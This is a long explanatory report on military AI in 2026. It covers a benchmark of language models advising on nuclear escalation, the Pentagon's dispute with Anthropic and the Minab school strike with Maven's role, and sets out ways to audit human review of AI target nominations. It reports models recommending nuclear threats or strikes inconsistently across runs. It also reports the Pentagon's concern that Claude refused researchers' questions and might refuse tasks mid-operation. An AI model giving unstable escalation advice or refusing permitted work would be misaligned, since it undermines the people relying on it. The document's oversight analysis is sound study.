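Payne's models played leaders, but a military staff would use a model as an adviser. The benchmark is closer to that role, though a real adviser can ask for more information, consult allies or attach conditions to a proposal. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, usually proposing instead to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

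The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experienced officers would threaten nuclear force less often. An earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options.

The answers often changed between runs, which may be the most useful finding for a planning staff. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks only once will see a single confident answer and won't know that another run might give the opposite one.

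The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and in about 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy or a bias in the training text, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

The two studies show that a model's caution in one test is weak evidence of caution in another, but neither can be used to predict how often a model would recommend escalation in a real crisis. A more direct test would compare the plans officers make for the same crisis with and without a model's advice. It would need to use the complete military platform, because instructions, documents and connected software can all change a model's behaviour.

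### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The American government began using Anthropic's products in 2024, and the company was the first advanced AI developer to supply agencies that do classified work. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

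Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses against companies from countries it regards as a threat. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

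Amodei argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, so "any lawful use" would have included them. Even Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed Claude's reported work in Maven, because a program that ranks targets for an officer is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

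The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would violate its terms. Commanders need to know beforehand what a tool will refuse to do. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon would have to test any replacement for the same problem.

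### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government under one of those laws. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and could not articulate a reason to believe the company would sabotage its model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns Anthropic's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply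 Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are compatible. The appeals court accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but decided that the law in its own case does not require one.

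### The replacements, and the position in December 2026

The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Michael said troops using Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he gave no error rates. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Using several suppliers also prevents any one company from stopping the work by refusing a task.

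Michael did not say what limits, if any, the other companies had kept in their contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). This gives the companies a strong incentive to accept the Pentagon's terms, but it does not show what they agreed to.

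In October a spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said Claude was part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months earlier. In the BBC report, carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, took the delay as a sign that such models are difficult to remove once they are part of a larger system.

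On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

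The request was still pending at last report, on 20 November. Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using it.

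## February to October 2026: The Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached about 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic. The Intercept (2026) reported that Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that the first days involved far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign. Maven generated hundreds of the first day's target coordinates, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times.

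On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about it comes from officials involved in the investigation who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published their account in September 2026 in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*.

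### A school on the land of a naval base

The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances appeared complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

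In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. It is unclear whether the analyst recognised a school or only noted new construction. Seven years later, the database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. US Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to CNN's sources cited in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

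One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. This differs slightly from Bloomberg's description but may not contradict it, since a factory could also be an IRGC facility. The Post's report, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, also quoted someone who knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

### From the database to the launch order

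In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such a list and assessing how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

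Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders normally review a nomination. The New Indian Express (2026) reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout this process. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a mistake, at least one would catch it 97% of the time. But if all five rely on the same database entry, they may all miss it for the same reason. The public accounts do not reveal which reviewers looked at recent images of the site.

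Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear whether the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven or in another program. If they appeared elsewhere, people who saw only Maven may have assumed the information was current because they saw no warning.

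### The missiles

The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires from ships. Munitions experts found that the fragments shown in photographs were consistent with Tomahawk parts, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate the missile. A geolocated video also shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base on the same day.

The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and parents had about half an hour or less to collect their children. Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors, relatives and Iranian media. One teacher was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps, and she said the second came less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved pupils to the prayer room and called parents before the second missile struck that area,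 which suggests a longer gap. The officials Bloomberg cited counted two missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three attacks.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. The UN figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Death toll | Who gave it | Basis |
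|---|---|---|
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media, according to KSL | Early count |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer | Early count |
| 156, including 120 pupils | The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | Replaced an earlier official total of 168 |
| At least 168 | A UN communication in July | Information the UN had received, not a final count |
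| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission, in September | The mission's investigation |
| At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars, as of October | Victims identified by name |

The prosecutor said 168 was the earlier total for everyone killed, so reports of 168 dead children may have misread it. His revised total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Doctors could identify many victims only through DNA tests.

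Airwars has found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, so a total of about 157 is much better supported than the higher figures. In March, before Airwars had found these sources, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that all the figures came from the Iranian government and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead.

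### The unpublished inquiry

By 5 March an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. He said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

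Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and that by September the report had been nearly complete for several months. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

In October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send its final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon could delay that deadline by keeping the investigation officially open, and in October it still described the investigation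 as ongoing.

The Atlantic reported on 22 November that the government had still not explained the strike. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone.

The public account of the inquiry therefore depends on anonymous officials. They had direct knowledge of it, but they chose what to tell reporters and said they could not share everything. Many news outlets repeated Bloomberg's findings without adding independent evidence. The claim about stale data is the best supported, because CNN's sources had already made it in March and anyone can check the commercial satellite images. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes mainly from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

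### One target every 86 seconds

Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare one target with recent satellite images, maps and public websites. Checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 analyst-hours, or about 83 people working the full 24 hours. With eight-hour shifts, it would take 250 people.

But most of this work could be done before the first missile was launched, because buildings do not move and the Minab site had probably been in the database for more than ten years. Ten analysts working eight hours a day could check 1,000 fixed sites in 25 days. The New Indian Express reports that planners had only days to assess and approve the targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed. If they had four eight-hour days, they would have needed 63 analysts to check the same sites.

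Planners could also have started by quickly checking a recent image of every site. At ten minutes per site, 20 people could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. This check would not show who works in an ordinary office building, but it could have shown a playground at Minab. The pace of the first day therefore does not explain why nobody caught the mistake beforehand.

### What might have prevented the strike

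The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described small errors that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision. Removing any one of several causes might have saved the school, but some causes mattered much more than others.

Correct data would almost certainly have prevented the strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues from the initial findings that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, not collateral damage from an attack on the base. If the database had listed the building as a school, planners would have had no reason to nominate it. Connecting the 2019 analyst's system to the database might not have prevented the strike, since someone would still have had to act on the note, and a reviewer who read only about a new wall could have left the military label in place.

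Heeding the alerts would probably have prevented the strike too, provided that whoever re-verified the site looked at a recent image. If most targets in Iran carried the same alert, commanders ignored a general problem rather than a specific doubt about Minab, and the information on many other targets struck that day may also have been out of date. The Pentagon has not published a figure for such targets.

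The case against Maven is weaker. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more from them than the contract promises.

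Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", according to Military Times. They pointed to stale data that people had maintained and fed to Maven. In March, officials familiar with the investigation had also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to a New York Times report relayed by Samaa TV. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

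This is consistent with what officials told Bloomberg in September, because software can work as designed while people rely on it for a check it does not perform. Even if a person approved the strike, Maven could have influenced the decision by putting the site on the list of recommended targets. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Without Maven, planners would have read the same wrong database entry, but they would have worked more slowly. They might have prepared a shorter target list that left out the Minab site or gave reviewers more time to examine it. If they had kept Maven but trusted it less, they would have had more reason to check for themselves how old the information was, but the officers who bypassed the alerts might have bypassed those checks too.

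The cuts to civilian-protection staff removed people whose job included mapping where civilians lived and gathered. The Pentagon had expanded this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Hegseth, several teams lost roughly 90% of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left between them. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. These reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

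Anyone on the team who reviewed the site would probably have recognised the school, but even a team of ten might never have reviewed it. At two hours per target, ten people could check 160 targets in four eight-hour days, and one person could check 16. If they had picked targets at random from a list of 1,000, the team of ten would have had a 16% chance of reviewing the school, and the one remaining person less than 2%. Starting earlier or giving priority to sites near homes would have improved those odds. Restoring the staff alone would have achieved little if commanders still excluded them from planning.

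The role of the order for a rapid opening assault is harder to judge because it acted through the other causes. The wrong label had survived for years without any rush, so extra time alone would not have corrected it. But if CNN's sources are right that officers bypassed the alerts because they were rushing to provide targets, a later start or a shorter list might have led them to re-verify the site. In that case, the order was a more important cause than trust in Maven.

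Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, suspected another cause. He told Military Times that the main problem was that the school was less than 100 yards from a military site. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, and his explanation does not fit later reports that the school site itself was on the target list. But he correctly guessed that the missiles had flown to coordinates someone had given them.

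### Software to recheck the targets

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many errors they had missed. The additions suggest that an automatic check of this kind was feasible, but they are not an admission that Maven was at fault.

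Such a check could save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and the software flags 8 of them along with 99 correctly labelled ones. At two hours per target, analysts would spend 214 hours examining the 107 flagged targets instead of 2,000 hours examining all of them. But two wrongly labelled targets would remain on the list, and reviewers might be less likely to question them because the software had not flagged them.

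The results also depend on what data the software can search. With only the target database, it may detect that an entry is old but not that the building is now a school. For that, it would need recent images, the school's website or notes such as the one from 2019. An alert also has little effect if a commander can dismiss it without giving a reason. A log of who dismissed each alert, and why, would at least let investigators trace the decision.

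### The UN finding and the American response

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

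News reports quote different names for the crime. EconoTimes gives "making a civilian object the object of an attack" for Minab, which an attacker commits by aiming at a civilian building. Hindustan Times quotes a finding of "launching indiscriminate attacks", which an attacker can commit by failing to distinguish between civilian and military targets. That finding covers both Minab and another American strike, which killed 22 people in Lamerd.

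An attacker can break the rule on precautions without meaning to hit civilians. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted children. The duty covers only feasible checks, but it would be difficult to argue that a check was not feasible here, because the American government had itself set the deadline for the attack and recent images of the site were commercially available.

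According to the Asser Institute, an attack is a war crime only if the attacker wilfully directs it at civilians or civilian objects, or launches it indiscriminately, so failing to check the target is not enough. An officer who sincerely believed the building was a naval facility did not intend to hit a school. In a passage quoted in *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, an article in the Iranian state-linked newspaper Kayhan, the mission answered that the United States knew there was a significant risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

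The bypassed alerts could be important evidence for that argument. If an officer dismissed an alert about the Minab site itself, it would be hard to deny that he knew of a risk. A general notice that intelligence on Iran was old would be weaker evidence, because it would not have identified the building. The Pentagon's records may show which kind of alerts they were and who saw them.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither explained what American forces had done to verify the target.

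## 2012 to 2026: Whether human approval amounts to human control

In spring 2026 Pete Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Lyngaas (2026) reports the remark in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* and explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. People also appear to have approved the strike on the Minab school. For more than a decade, governments and campaigners have argued about what a person must know and be able to do before approval counts as control.

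### Two phrases for the human role

The dispute took shape in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Within days, the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting "meaningful human control" the following year.

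Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws four conditions from the literature. A person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it works, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the result. American officials describe "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word. In their view, human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. The table gives a common reading of each phrase.

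| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | People understand how the system behaves and limit its targets, area and running time | The weapon passes tests and reviews, and a commander judges that it suits the mission |
| At approval | The person has enough time and evidence to decide, and is free to refuse | The amount of judgment varies with the situation, and one decision may cover many attacks |
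| During the attack | Someone can follow what the system is doing and stop it | Nobody has to watch every attack if the weapon keeps to the commander's intentions |

Suppose a commander sends ten drones over a valley for an hour to destroy rocket launchers, and jamming soon cuts the radio link. If the drones had passed their tests and the valley was empty of civilians when the drones launched, the commander may well have exercised appropriate judgment. But on a strict reading of "meaningful human control", the commander lost control when the link was cut. Some supporters of the phrase would accept tight limits on area and time as control exercised in advance.

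Neither standard sets a minimum time for an approval. An army could adopt either one and still argue that the twenty-second checks an Israeli officer described satisfy it.

Both phrases also come from a debate about autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues argue that software for nominating targets raises a different problem, because it lets people offload the task of deciding who might live or die even when the decision formally remains theirs. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon knows he is deciding to attack, but one who confirms a nomination may feel that the software has already decided. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, therefore covers AI that helps decide whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians.

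### Experiments on automation bias

Human approval can prevent a mistake only if the person notices it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using a 2022 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They published the final version in 2024.

Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten attempts of seven or ten seconds each, and some images hid part of the aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

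People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more experience tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the study's two questions about how AI works, so even the most experienced group included few experts, and the study provides little evidence about them.

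Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 cases (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

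Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so they are less useful for judging how often a reviewer adopts a machine's mistake. Looking only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and concludes that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This probably overstates their distrust, because the 516 rounds it counts seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, and the 229 counted as rejections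 really were rejections, cadets ignored good advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, many had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. However, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that a reassuring description can sway future officers.

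### From cadets to commanders

Neither experiment can show how often a wartime commander would approve a wrong target. Participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the software's nomination first. The AI in the experiments was also wrong half the time. People get less practice at catching errors when a system is nearly always right, and a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

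The experiments covered only one kind of mistake, following bad advice. The other kind is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. That was a danger at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale information.

The study also did not reproduce the conditions of war. Nobody was exhausted, no superior was demanding more targets, and no one could die from a mistake. The cadets volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Cadets also differ from other students in ways the researchers could not measure, so the study does not prove that West Point's training made them more careful.

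The January 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues instead measured public support, asking 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and among lethal uses it fell as automation increased. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). A weapon used for attack would probably have scored lower.

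People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions supported that system less than others did, but supported military AI in general about as much. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. The survey took place before the Iran war and did not include Ukraine, Israel or Russia. It shows that the public cares whether a human decides, but respondents were not asked how long that human should spend reviewing the evidence.

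### Speed, lost links and fewer errors

The case for letting a machine act alone is clearest in missile defence. Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Waiting for a person to approve the shot could use up most of that time. The best reply is that few targets resemble a missile, which carries no passengers and leaves no time for a second look. The Minab site, by contrast, had been in a database for years. Even in missile defence, acting quickly can lead to mistakes, as when the Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft.

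Lost radio links are a second reason for autonomy. Wood and colleagues regard reliability as the main concern with drones that finish an attack alone, because a person has already made the important choices. They question a South Korean anti-tank missile advertised as trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which would make only about four to nine hours of video. Frames from thousands of places would train the software far better than one long film, so their variety matters more than their number.

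The stronger objection to letting a drone act autonomously after it loses its link to the pilot is that the scene can change once nobody is watching. That risk is small if the drone is five seconds from a tank the pilot selected. It is much larger if the drone spends an hour searching for a target, so permission for the first kind of attack should not automatically cover the second.

Supporters also argue that software is consistent because it does not get tired, frightened or vengeful, and that it could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's true altitude on their consoles but acted on a false report. If machines did kill fewer civilians, insisting on human approval would lead to more civilian deaths.

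But consistent software also repeats its mistakes. If 100 crews each have a 2% chance of mistaking a certain type of ambulance for a military lorry, about two will attack it, but all 100 may if they use software with the same blind spot. No public trial appears to have compared autonomous weapons with soldiers in places where civilians were present, so the claim that the weapons make fewer errors remains a hypothesis. Engineers can try to design a weapon that avoids civilians, but experts told Lyngaas that the technology is not ready to judge how much civilian harm is acceptable and should never be given that task.

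### Unpredictability, dignity and responsibility

Critics of autonomous weapons point out that designers cannot test every situation a weapon will meet. Wood and colleagues note that swarms make this harder, because their drones may coordinate in ways so alien to people that nobody can supervise the behavior or explain it afterwards. Defenders reply that commanders can't fully predict their soldiers either, and that commanders can restrict a weapon to a small area, a short time and one type of target. Such limits reduce the damage a mistake can do but don't make it easier to foresee. A commander can also question a soldier and give new orders, which is impossible with a weapon that has lost its communications link.

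The objection from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. On this view, a decision to kill someone requires a being that understands what it is taking away. The best reply is that people already kill without seeing their victims, as an artillery crew may, and that a civilian would presumably rather be spared by an accurate machine than killed by a careless gunner. This is a good answer to the claim that killing by machine is always worse. It is less convincing when software singles out a man because of his phone calls, since an artillery crew does not judge individuals that way.

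If an opaque system kills civilians, investigators may find nobody who made a blameworthy choice. Defenders of such systems answer that the commander who released the weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon. But a criminal conviction usually depends on what the commander knew or intended, which lawyers dispute in the Minab case. Adding a human approver does not solve the problem by itself, because a reviewer with thirty seconds and a false summary can be blamed for an error he had no means of finding.

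Critics also fear that leaders will be more willing to use force if machines take the risks. Cruise missiles raise the same worry, and supporters can fairly reply that a government should not expose its troops to avoidable danger just to make war less attractive. There is little evidence either way, because nobody can count the wars that leaders decided not to start.

Rivalry between states makes these arguments harder to settle, since a country that holds back may expect others not to. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch rejected that reasoning in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. She argued that the United States was ignoring its ability to set international norms, and pointed to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Her argument concerns long-term influence and does not address how a commander could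 stop a faster enemy drone today.

### Approval under time pressure

Wood and colleagues warn that as combat speeds up, armed forces may come to see humans as a bottleneck. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

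The short time available for each decision explains their concern. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a 20-person Maven cell could spend little more than a minute of one person's time on each. If software nominates twice as many targets, commanders must find more reviewers, drop some targets or accept less scrutiny of each one. They could accept less scrutiny and still comply with a rule that a human must approve every strike.

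The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the military's account of how long its reviewers take. The commission cannot pass or amend bills.

In a March letter, more than 120 House Democrats had already asked Hegseth more specifically whether people review AI output "and at what point", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The timing of the review matters because software may have removed better options before anyone sees the list. In July three House members from both parties introduced a bill to ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight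 of AI weapons* (2026). Whether such a decision protects anyone depends on how likely the reviewer is to find a mistake, which an auditor can measure.

### An audit of 1,000 nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and reviewers reject 10. Even if all 10 rejections are correct, the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors. The table shows the results if some of the rejected nominations were valid targets.

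| The 10 rejected nominations | Errors caught | Errors among the 990 approved | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were wrong | 10 (20%) | 40 | 4.0% |
| Half were wrong | 5 (10%) | 45 | 4.5% |
| Reviewers picked them at random | About 0.5 (1%) | About 49.5 | 5.0% |

At best, human review reduced the error rate from 5% to 4%, because 10 rejections could remove no more than 10 of the 50 errors among the 1,000 nominations. The share of errors caught cannot exceed the number of rejections divided by the number of errors. An overseer should therefore ask for the rejection rate first, but needs an estimate of the errors to interpret it. If only 10 of the nominations had been wrong, the same 10 rejections could have caught every error. A high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers were careful either. Reviewers who rejected 200 nominations at random would also catch about 20%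 of the errors, but would throw out about 190 valid targets.

In practice, an auditor would not know the number 50 in advance. An independent team has to re-examine a random sample using recent images and sources that the original reviewers did not rely on. If it checks 200 approved nominations and finds 8 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, or roughly 20 to 76 mistakes among the 990 approvals. The team should also sample the rejections to check whether reviewers are rejecting the right nominations.

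Second, the overseer should request the full spread of times per case, not just the average. Reviewers who average three minutes may have spent 20 seconds on each of 900 nominations and 27 minutes on each of the other 100. The times should be separated by type of target, because a few seconds may be reasonable for an incoming missile but not for a house.

Reviewers also need access to the original evidence, because a long review is of little use if everyone reads the same mistaken summary. The system can record whether reviewers opened the images and intercepts behind a nomination, and how old that material was. An overseer can then calculate the share of approvals for which someone looked at recent evidence from outside the target database.

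Tests with planted errors measure reviewers' performance more directly. Testers put false nominations into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 10 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%. The planted cases should resemble real mistakes, such as an outdated entry for a barracks that has become a clinic, because obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. A technical block must keep the planted cases from reaching a weapon. Running these tests in exercises is safer, but reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently.

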